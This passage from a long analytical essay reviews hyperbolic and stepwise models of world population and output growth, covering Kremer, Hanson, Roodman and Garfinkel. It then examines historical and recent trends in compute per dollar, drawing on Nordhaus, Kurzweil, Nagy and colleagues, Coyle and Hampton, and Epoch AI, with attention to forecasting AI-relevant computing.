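- from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, more than 90,000 years;
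- from 10,000 BC to the year 1, about 1,900 years;
- from the year 1 to 1600, about 950 years;
- in the 1960s, about 34 years.

Kremer's evidence that the relationship broke down after 1960 depended on how he weighted the data. An equally weighted regression showed a clear break around 1970, but one that gave more weight to long periods did not. He thought there had been a change in any case, because war and plague had pushed growth below the trend in earlier centuries, whereas this time people had become richer and were having fewer children. He extended the model to allow for this. In the extended model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income gradually rises, and above some level of income, further rises reduce population growth.

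Anything else that accelerated over the same period could also explain a correlation over time, so Kremer looked for a second test in regions that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people everywhere had started with similar technology and lived at similar densities, the larger regions would have had more inventors and should have progressed faster.

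By 1500 the regions' level of technology followed that order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farming and calendars, then Australia, and then Tasmania. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or way of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

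That ranking is suggestive, but the five places differed in much besides population. A large continent, for example, also has more plants and animals to domesticate. The model did less well at predicting population densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to set g to about six times the value implied by his regression over time, and the model then gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, against an estimated 0.36. He suggested that differences in land quality and errors in the population estimates could explain part of the gap, and that his assumption of instant diffusion within each region could also contribute.

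### A hyperbola only since 1700

Kremer treated a million years of world population growth as one process. Yakovenko refitted the data in stages and found hyperbolic growth only in the last few centuries.

He used a simple graphical test. A hyperbola curves upward on a logarithmic chart, but so do many other functions. If population follows N = C/(T − t), however, its reciprocal 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. The reciprocal of population since 1700 soon settles onto a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, and it stays close to that line until about 2000.

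From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently until 1700. Yakovenko fitted the whole period up to 1700 with a growth rate that is the sum of a constant term and a term proportional to population. In this fit, the two terms became equal in 1191, when the population was 390 million. Moravec used the same equation to model people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them.

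His fit to the period before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, and his fit to the period after 1700 in 2030. The rate at which the world was adding people roughly quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Someone using his method in 1700 would therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries too late. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years of the right date, and it suggests that the apparent consistency of the early forecasts depended a good deal on the choice of equation and data.

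Yakovenko modified the hyperbola to describe the slowdown since 2000, so that population peaks where the original formula would have become infinite. The fitted curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The peak already looks too low. Population was 8.06 billion in 2023, on the World Bank figures he used, and was growing by roughly 70 million a year, fast enough to reach 8.23 billion by about the beginning of 2026. The steep fall comes from the symmetrical formula he chose, since the data he fitted contain no decline. His evidence for a break after 2000 is much stronger than his forecast of what follows.

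### World output as a series of growth modes

Population became a poorer guide to humanity's productive capacity once incomes started to rise. Output reflects both population and income per head, but nobody recorded it for most of history. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) assembled estimates reaching back a million years. He took his modern figures for income per head from Angus Maddison's estimates, which begin in 1820. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong inferred earlier incomes from population growth, using a relationship between the two that held from about 1850 to 1950. The early output figures are therefore largely derived from population estimates, so a hyperbola fitted to them doesn't independently confirm one fitted to population.

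*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on a later version of DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these ended in 1975, after which the interval lengthened to 20 years or more.

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated hardware with Moravec, thought a smooth curve was the wrong description. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats the economy as the sum of four parts, each with its own fixed doubling time. A fast-growing part starts out too small to notice, eventually outgrows the rest and then sets the overall growth rate.

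| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

This sum fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the sum because it has eight adjustable numbers (a size and a doubling time for each mode), while the hyperbola has three. Even so, the hyperbola's date was only four years away when Hanson revised the paper, and it has since passed without the predicted growth.

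He could not say what the 58-year mode was, and it seemed to appear only because the change from farming to industry had been more gradual than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried a second version with three modes and an extra parameter for each transition that sets how abruptly one mode replaces another. This version had as many parameters as the first and fitted slightly better. In this fit, the change to farming was abrupt, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and the change to industry was very gradual.

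Hanson preferred the second version, but it has fit later data poorly. In it, industry doubles every 6.3 years, about 11% growth a year, but does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020. Growth in world output should therefore have been accelerating for decades, but according to Roodman, output took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The four-part sum, which has a steady doubling time of 15 years, comes closer but is also too fast.

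People remember the paper for its forecast of a further acceleration. If the next mode is as much faster than industry as earlier modes were than their predecessors, the second version gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The first version gives about 18 days to 4 years, and if industry lasts for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, the change could come in 2032 or 2066. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the change "within a century or so". The forecast extrapolates from three or four past transitions, so the estimate in weeks is much less reliable than its precision suggests.

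Roodman's more basic objection was that the sum, taken literally, implies that the industrial economy was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Running a 15-year doubling back that far gives a quantity with about 40,000 zeros after the decimal point. Hanson had suggested a better interpretation, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density. But then the size of the economy affects how fast it can grow, as in a hyperbola, except that the effect comes in steps.

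### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, kept the hyperbola and improved the statistics. Historical shocks can have lasting effects. An epidemic that delays an important invention by a thousand years also reduces output in every century that follows. Ordinary curve fitting ignores this because it treats the gap between each estimate and the curve as independent of the others.

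His model therefore applies a random shock at each instant and carries its effects forward. Informally,

growth rate of output = s · y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is output, s and δ are constants, and B corresponds to b in the general equation. The method comes from finance, where analysts use similar equations for prices and interest rates. For any starting point it gives a whole range of possible later outputs with a probability for each, and Roodman chose the values of the constants that made the recorded history most likely.

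For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving shocks aside, each doubling would take about 68% as long as the one before. The acceleration is milder than Kremer's, but output still reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for this is 2047. The probability that the explosion never comes is about 10^−69 under the model. That number holds only if the model is right, and the chance that it is wrong is many orders of magnitude larger.

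Most of the historical estimates fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's ranges for them, which Roodman counted in the model's favour. But if the ranges were the right width, only about a fifth of the estimates would fall in that band. Real shocks may have been smaller than the model assumes, or the estimates may be smoother than history was, which would not be surprising when scholars have filled the gaps between a few known dates.

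The model did worse at the two turning points that matter most here. When Roodman fitted it to data ending in 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. In an earlier draft of his paper, Roodman says the model also handled the stable growth of recent decades poorly, and suggests that a version with several variables might do better.

A rough calculation shows the size of the second problem. With B at 0.55 and output reaching infinity 28 years later, output in 2019 should have been growing by about 6.5% a year and should double by 2028. Growth averaged less than 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has been about 3% a year since then. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. Growth would have to start accelerating very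 soon for that to happen.

Roodman also rejected infinite output. He thought the fit might point to a large acceleration, most plausibly caused by AI, or to instability, because his model can turn from explosive growth to collapse once it includes natural resources that growth uses up. He argued that economists have better reasons to expect acceleration than constant growth. If labour, capital and technology all feed back into one another, growth is almost never constant, and standard theory gets a constant rate only by assuming one. In his model, growth can accelerate even as research problems get harder and research of the kind that Bloom and colleagues measured becomes less productive, because a larger economy increases every input at once.

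### Poor data and sudden steps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether growth had accelerated smoothly. The debate in the comments on his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Roodman joined, is the most useful exchange on these models.

Garfinkel's first objection concerns the data. Growth rates before modern times depend on small differences between uncertain totals, and the four sets of population estimates in Kremer's own appendix and tables differ widely. For 4000 BC, one set gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. For about the year 1, the estimates range from 133 million to 300 million. In Kremer's main series, population grew from 170 to 265 million over the next thousand years, a rate that would double it in about 1,600 years. In another, it grew from 300 to 310 million, a rate that would take over 20,000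 years to double it and is slower than the average since the invention of farming. Kremer found that population was related to its growth rate in every set, but this establishes only that there was some kind of long-run acceleration, not whether growth was speeding up steadily in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

The second objection is that growth may have changed in steps. A curve through a few upward steps can look like a hyperbola even when no steady feedback connects them. Garfinkel gathered radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought a distinct acceleration in several regions. He considered Hanson's series of exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thought it most likely that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. He also argued that Kremer's regressions added little to the obvious fact that population growth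 had increased.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was often testing the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to size (B = 1), and had mainly rejected that case. But any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He also defended Kremer as the only earlier researcher to have properly checked whether the errors in such a model behave as random errors should. Without that check, he pointed out, a researcher could fit any curve and dismiss whatever it failed to explain as noise.

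He largely accepted the argument for steps. He had built the simpler model partly to find out whether the Industrial Revolution could be explained as noise around a smooth trend, and the result for 1820 suggested that it could not. But he did not accept that steps make a singularity less likely. If each mode is many times faster than the last and arrives sooner, as in Hanson's extrapolation, an endless series of steps also fits into a finite time. The steps fit the data better than the hyperbola, but their theory is less clear, since he knew of no simple set of equations that would produce them.

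Another participant in the *Singularity* discussion offered a way to combine the two views. Smooth growth within each region can produce what looks like a step in the world figures, because a small group growing much faster than the rest of the world hardly changes the total until it has become large. The same participant accepted Garfinkel's main point that the data are too poor to show how much growth had accelerated before the Industrial Revolution.

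The objections weaken the case against a fixed doubling time less. Even if the early population estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, the population cannot have doubled every 34 years throughout history. At that rate, counting back from 3 billion people in 1960 gives a population of two in about the year 920.

### The break around 1960

The blogger Scott Alexander's *1960: the year the singularity was cancelled* gives the best-known account of why the acceleration ended. In the older pattern, a richer world fed more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer. Once rising incomes came with smaller families, extra wealth no longer produced extra researchers in the same way. Alexander labelled the essay "very speculative" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) and credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

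His explanation is close to Kremer's, and Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If ideas become harder to find, exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Davidson argues that in such models it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880, but that growth would accelerate again if extra output produced extra people. Growth could therefore have been hyperbolic before 1960 and steady since then, because the link between output and population changed.

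The precise date matters less than one would expect from the name. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, while output doubled fastest in the fifteen years to 1975. According to Roodman, income per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, so one of the leading economies grew steadily for more than a century before world growth stopped accelerating. Part of the world acceleration came from other countries catching up.

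It is harder to say whether the old pattern could return. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that the record supports the possibility of radically faster growth, but notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Some of those slowdowns lasted centuries, though, so a forecaster interested in the next thirty years can't count on a recovery in time.

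### From world growth to computers

A hyperbolic fit to population is evidence that people produce ideas and that ideas once led to more people. For computing power to follow a hyperbola, better computers would have to produce the research that improves them. Ten thousand years of population estimates don't show how well computers do research, so this link could be weak even if population growth had kept accelerating. It could also be strong even though the human link has weakened, and Alexander himself suggested that AI might turn wealth into researchers again.

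The lack of a constant doubling time for world population and output over millennia does not rule one out for a single technology over fifty years. In Hanson's model, each growth mode has a fixed doubling time while it dominates, and Hanson observed that individual activities often grow exponentially, far faster than the economy around them. Transistors per chip doubled every two years during the decades when growth in world population and output stopped accelerating.

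Hanson added that such activities almost always slow down when the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. The long series constrain forecasts about computing through this limit. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the chip industry kept transistor counts doubling while hiring researchers much faster than world population grew. It cannot take a rising share of the world's workforce forever. If its share stopped rising and computers did not substitute for additional researchers, research effort could grow only as fast as population, now a little under 1% a year, or one doubling in about 75 years. With returns to research at the baseline value of 5, transistor counts would eventually double about every 15 years instead of every two.

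## A century of compute per dollar

No single doubling time fits the whole record of compute per dollar, although researchers disagree about whether the pace rose gradually or jumped. Estimates reach back to clerks working with pencil and paper, so researchers can use them to test whether computing had a steady doubling time before the first chips, made around 1959, and whether new kinds of machine kept progress going when older kinds stopped improving. Transistor counts can't test either, because they begin with the first chips.

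### Putting clerks and computers on one scale

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gathers prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to personal computers on sale in 2006. It measures computing power relative to hand calculation, with a value of one for a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

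Until the Second World War almost every commercial machine could only add, so Nordhaus compared early machines by how long an addition took. He assumed that their operators multiplied by adding repeatedly. One of his sources is a 1909 report by the Burroughs company, in which a clerk used a Burroughs machine to do nine minutes' worth of adding in a minute and a half. The speed of the abacus was harder to estimate. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator, which would put the abacus at about four and a half times hand speed. But the lowest Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% above hand calculation.

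For later machines, he used formulas that combine calculating speed with memory and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once), then instructions per second, and finally benchmark suites, which time a computer on a set of programs. To find the cost of a calculation, he spread each machine's price over 2,000 hours of use a year, allowed 10% each for interest and depreciation, added estimated operating costs, and removed inflation.

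Nordhaus joined one scale to the next across a trillionfold range, so errors could have built up. As a check, he timed a Dell personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It ran at 470 billion times the speed of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion according to his chained index. The two figures are close, but the check covered only arithmetic. Modern computers also do many things that no machine could do a century ago, so he thought the price of computation had, if anything, fallen faster than his figures indicate.

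Computing performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since hand calculation, depending on the measure. In his detailed results, between 1850 and 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, calculations per inflation-adjusted dollar about 7 trillion-fold, and calculations for the price of an hour's work about 73 trillion-fold.

### The break around 1944

A factor of seven trillion is about 43 doublings, or one every 3.6 years if spread evenly over 156 years, but prices didn't change at quite that pace in any of the periods Nordhaus examined. The table gives his estimates of how fast the cost of computing fell. The rates are logarithmic, so 69.3% a year means that compute per dollar doubled every year.

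| Period | Annual fall in cost | Doubling time of compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

The break most likely came in 1944, although the data can't distinguish that year from the years on either side. Nordhaus called the break the "major surprise" of his comparison between periods. The best calculators before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as calculating by hand, while the typical machine of the 1950s was more than 100,000 times as fast.

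Nordhaus's change of performance measure can't have produced the break in the trend. He stopped relying on addition times in about 1944, when the trend also changed, but from 1900 to 1978 his index grew at very nearly the same rate as the speed of addition alone. Poor data can't explain the break either. He had performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and found that estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. An error of that size spread over 45 years would change the growth rate by about 2.4 percentage points a year, but the growth rate changed by more than 40 points at the break.

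Guzey and colleagues suggest that new technologies keep progress going as gains from old ones diminish. This fits the series in the 1940s, when electronic machines with stored programs replaced mechanical calculators. The later moves from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits brought no detectable acceleration, although progress might have slowed without them. Progress was fastest from 1985 to 1995, when computers used microprocessors throughout and their basic design dated from 1946.

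Since 1945 the cost of computing has fallen by an average of 45% a year, so compute per dollar has doubled about every 18 months. This average happens to match the popular version of Moore's law, but the rate in each individual period after 1965 does not. Progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, though Nordhaus could not date the slowdown precisely or explain it. It then accelerated around 1985, and the statistical evidence for that acceleration is almost as strong as for the one around 1945.

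### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil had looked at much the same history and seen steady acceleration. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 had bought from 49 well-known machines since 1900. They belong to five technologies:

- electromechanical machines like those that processed the 1890 American census;
- relay machines, including one used for wartime code-breaking;
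- vacuum-tube computers, among them the one that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS;
- transistor machines used in the first space launches;
- personal computers built from integrated circuits.

Moore's law covers only the last group. Kurzweil argued that when one technology runs out of improvements, another takes over and the trend continues. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

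Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be a gain of about 10,000 times, whereas Nordhaus's growth rates give about 12 times, nearly all of it after 1945. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of machines, since a machine tends to become famous by being far ahead of what most people were using. Nordhaus also included the cost of running machines, which falls slowly if each one needs a clerk. Early machines are also hard to rate. The census tabulator processed about one card every two seconds, but Nordhaus notes that it could only count, not subtract, multiply or divide, so any figure for its calculations per second depends on how one defines a calculation.

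If the growth rate in Kurzweil's double exponential tripled between about 1930, the middle of his first period, and 2001, then that rate doubles about every 45 years. The doubling time for compute per dollar should therefore fall from one year in 2001 to six months in about 2046. This acceleration is much gentler than the word "singularity" suggests, but it would still have a large effect. Compute per dollar would double about 65 times between 2001 and 2046, instead of 45 times at a constant one-year pace, making the final figure roughly a million times larger.

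*Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) accepts Kurzweil's idea that technologies take over from one another, but not his claim that growth accelerates. It claims that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, while computation in general follows "a pure exponential" that depressions and world wars did not meaningfully change. This is the strongest claim for a fixed doubling time. It conflicts with the break in trend that Nordhaus found and with Kurzweil's own doubling times, and a chart that looks straight is weak evidence for it when the vertical axis covers so many powers of ten.

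### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that regular doublings had never existed, even in chips. In the trends he fitted to Intel's microprocessors, transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Processing speed, in instructions per second, took somewhat more than three years to double.

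The end points of his data suggest much more regular growth. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every two years. The count caught up partly because Intel had begun to put cache memory, which stores data in use for fast access, on the processor chip. Two versions of its Celeron processor, launched a couple of months apart in 1998, had 7.5 million and 19 million transistors, and the difference was added cache. The average can therefore look steady even when what is being counted changes. Mollick likewise thought the law had seemed accurate because people revised it whenever the industry changed.

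Tuomi also showed that the choice of dates can make the trend on a chart look straighter. Chip makers offered 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but 1983 might be a better date judging by the number shipped. People who chart Moore's law rarely explain which date they use, and moving points by up to seven years can bring quite irregular data closer to a line.

Tuomi's case on prices is less secure. He reviewed studies that adjust computer prices for quality and found that someone writing in about 1990 could have claimed falls of 20 to 30% a year. He converted these into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times for growth of 20 and 30% a year. A price falling at those rates halves in about 37 or 23 months. Kurzweil pointed out errors of this kind in his reply. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the studies did not support a halving every 18 months, so Tuomi was right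 that people who quoted that figure had not taken it from computer prices.

The correction matters less than the later trend, which was toward faster price declines. Tuomi cites estimates that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. The halving time therefore shrank from 42 months to 20 and then 16. This is poor evidence for a regular doubling, but Kurzweil would have predicted this kind of irregularity. Intel's transistor counts do not refute his main claim either, because it was about the price of computation across several technologies.

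Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the figures price different things. Official American figures show personal computer prices falling at a logarithmic rate of 29% a year between 1990 and 2004, which halves them every 29 months. Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 58% a year between 1990 and 2002, halving every 14 months. The official index tracked the prices of components, and most of what people paid for a computer no longer went on calculation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer containing it cost $809. The difference covered drives, ports, software, assembly and the box.

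Nordhaus's series is more relevant to forecasting AI because AI developers buy arithmetic. The measured doubling time still depends on the benchmark. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar doubled every 13 months on his index and every 16 months on WorldBench, a set of tests for personal computers. By 2002, the two measures differed by a factor of about 2.7.

### Six series and a test for curvature

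Nordhaus looked for breaks and Kurzweil drew a curve, but neither formally compared the two descriptions. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) did so in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, using data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006.

Koh and Magee measured technologies by what they do for users, whatever the devices are made of. They tracked both performance and performance per dollar for information storage, transmission and calculation. Storage runs from punch cards to optical disks, transmission from single cables to optical fibre, and calculation from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic chart, which assumes a constant doubling time.

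Like them, Nagy and colleagues kept a device only if it beat all earlier ones, so nobody has to track every product on the market. The resulting series describe the best available technology, and a missing record in a thinly documented decade can make progress look slower than it was.

They then replaced the straight line with a more flexible formula, a standard statistical device called the Box–Cox transformation. If y is performance and t is the date,

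(y^λ − 1)/λ = α + βt,

where α and β are constants and λ controls the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the left side becomes log y and growth is exponential. If λ is −1, the left side is 1 − 1/y, so the reciprocal of y falls in a straight line, which is the test that Yakovenko applied to population. Differentiating the formula gives the general growth equation with b = −λ. A negative λ therefore means hyperbolic growth, and a positive one means that doubling times lengthen.

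The doubling time at any moment changes by 0.693 · λ years per year, so if λ is negative, it falls linearly to zero at the singularity. For example, if λ is −0.04 and the doubling time was two years in 2000, it would have been about 4.8 years in 1900 and 3.4 years in 1950, and it would reach zero in 2072.

Nagy and colleagues allowed for lasting shocks, as Roodman later did in his work on world output. They let the errors at different dates be correlated, with the correlation fading exponentially with the time between them. Forty points that stray from the trend together contain less information than forty independent ones, so ignoring the correlation makes a fit look more certain than it is.

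Even with this allowance, λ was significantly below zero in all six series. The data are inconsistent with a constant doubling time for any of storage, transmission or calculation, whether or not performance is divided by cost. But the six results are not fully independent, because the series for speed and speed per dollar include many of the same machines, and advances in electronics improved all three technologies.

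Nagy and colleagues calculated a singularity date for each series, as von Foerster and his colleagues had for population, but judged the errors much too large for the dates to mean anything. The illustration above suggests why. The doubling time would reach zero in 2096 if λ were −0.03 instead of −0.04, and in 2058 if it were −0.05. It takes much less data to show that λ is negative than to estimate its size precisely.

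They also suggested a mechanism in which a record-breaking machine needs many separate advances and appears when the last one is ready. Its date is then the latest of many random dates, which in most cases follows one of three standard probability distributions. If the cost of a technology falls as its arrival becomes less surprising, one distribution produces hyperbolic growth, one produces slower-than-exponential growth, and the borderline case between them produces exponential growth. But the hyperbolic version requires a date by which every advance is certain to have arrived, and that date is the singularity. The mechanism therefore explains how hyperbolic growth could arise but gives no reason to expect it.

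### One bend or two straight lines

Besides the hyperbola, Nagy and colleagues fitted two other alternatives to a straight line, Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential. The two-piece exponential has one constant doubling time up to some year and another after it, and they estimated that year from the data.

Curves with more adjustable parameters nearly always fit better, so the comparison uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalizes each extra parameter. With 50 data points, adding a parameter improves the BIC only if it improves the fit by more than about 3.9 points. The parameter counts below include two that describe the errors.

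| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Result on the six series | Later doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | rejected in all six | constant |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | better score than the hyperbola in five | constant after the break |
| Hyperbola | 5 | better score than the double exponential in four | shrink to zero at a finite date |
| Double exponential | 5 | third in a close race | shrink but never reach zero |

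The differences among the last three were too small to be conclusive. The record shows that computing improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, but not whether the pace rose throughout or changed once and then held steady.

The curves lie close together over the past but separate quickly afterwards. Kurzweil's doubling times are three years in about 1930 and one year in 2001. If the doubling time stayed at one year after 2001, compute per dollar would double 29 times by 2030, growing by a factor of about 500 million. A double exponential through the same two values gives 37 doublings, or a factor of about 100 billion. A hyperbola through them gives 60 doublings, a factor of more than a billion billion, and reaches infinity in 2036.

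Choosing breakpoints after seeing the data makes the two-piece fit look better than it should. Nagy and colleagues quote a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that one can "tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". The problem remains when a computer chooses the year, because a search over every possible year has many chances to find an apparent break. A standard test treats the year as just one more adjustable number, so it exaggerates the evidence for a break. Nordhaus's break in the 1940s is too large to be explained by this bias, but the bias could easily mislead in a series where the growth rate rose only by half.

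There is also no natural limit on the number of breaks. A second may improve the fit, and Nordhaus's figures contain a strong candidate in 1985. For this reason, Nagy and colleagues expected the two-piece exponential to forecast badly, even though it scored well. Unlike Nordhaus, they declined to treat their fitted break years as technological revolutions.

The change in machines makes it even harder to tell whether growth sped up gradually or suddenly. Most of the evidence on this comes from the decades around the break, when programmable computers replaced adding machines. An error of a factor of two or three in converting between such different devices would not erase the overall acceleration, but it could make a gradual change look sudden or a sudden one look gradual. More precise measurement would not fully solve this, because no exact number of calculator additions is equivalent to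 one computer program.

Someone who assumes a fixed doubling time can accept these results and start the trend line after the break. Nagy and colleagues' tests of the whole record don't rule that out, but the forecast depends on which break one chooses. Compute per dollar would grow by a factor of about 700,000 in thirty years at Nordhaus's average rate since 1945, and by a factor of nearly 600 million at his average rate since 1985.

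## Compute per dollar and training compute since 2000

Nordhaus's record of computing prices ends in 2006, before most of the hardware that trains today's AI systems existed. Later estimates of the doubling time for compute per dollar range from about one year to more than twenty, depending on the kind of chip, how its speed is measured and the years covered. Training compute has grown much faster, doubling about every five months since 2020, and most of that growth has come from higher spending.

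### Ordinary processors

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most computers. They took speeds from tests by SPEC, a consortium of computer vendors, and matched each chip with its price at release. SPEC changed its tests twice in those years, so they linked the versions using machines that had been tested on more than one. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 version and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so a score of 19.72 on the 2017 version converts to 166 on the 2006 scale.

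SPEC's speed tests time a single task, while its rate tests measure how many tasks a machine finishes in a given time. A chip with several processing cores can work on several tasks at once, which raises its rate score much more than its speed score. The table shows how many years compute per dollar took to double on each test. Coyle and Hampton report their estimates as percentages, but these are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so their 1.4% a year for recent CPUs means growth of about 3.3%.

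| Chips and test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, whole numbers, rate | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| CPUs, whole numbers, speed | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| CPUs, numbers with fractions, rate | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| CPUs, numbers with fractions, speed | 1.9 | 3.6 | cost rose |
| CPUs, average of the four | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| Graphics chips | – | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in costs has slowed only since the mid-2010s. But in their own CPU price data, the fall had already slowed after 2005. The average doubling time more than doubled, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four tests. They chose the break years in advance, 2005 because a physical limit on chips had just begun to matter and 2015 to space the breaks evenly. This avoids the bias of searching the data for a break, but their results don't date the slowdown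 very closely.

The 21-year average doubling time for 2015 to 2022 overstates the slowdown because it includes one test on which computation became more expensive, fast enough to double its cost in five years. The other three tests together give a doubling time of about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI demand and pandemic chip shortages may have raised prices, though the slowdown began before the shortages and the pandemic.

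### One set of graphics chips, two trends

AI developers mostly train their systems on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Chip makers designed GPUs for video games, and researchers began using them for machine learning in about 2010.

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, fitted a single exponential to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Compute per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning work, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories buying better chips as their budgets grew. When it kept only the chip with the most compute per dollar each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years.

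All of these are slower than "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which would be a doubling every 13 months. Huang was talking about performance, not price, but Epoch found that performance alone doubled only every 2.3 years.

Coyle and Hampton used Epoch's data for the graphics chips in their table. When they allowed the trend to change in 2015, they found a doubling time of 2.1 years before that and 3.7 years after. The change was statistically significant, which favours a slowdown over a steady doubling every two and a half years. But even with the change included, release date explained less than half of the variation in cost between chips, so a forecaster could defend either trend.

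The overall trend also depends on how much computing people do on each kind of chip. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this, so they tried several assumptions. After 2015, the combined cost of computing was halving about every 16 years if GPUs did 5% of the work by 2022, and every three and a half years if they did half of it.

### The chips that AI developers actually bought

Sales figures remove some of this guesswork. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series based on estimated sales of 24 AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It calculates

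performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold),

where the sums run over all the chips sold in that quarter. This is the average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. A remarkable chip that hardly anyone buys barely moves it.

On this measure, compute per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. That is faster than Epoch's estimate for GPUs up to 2021 and more than twice as fast as Coyle and Hampton's estimate for 2015 to 2022.

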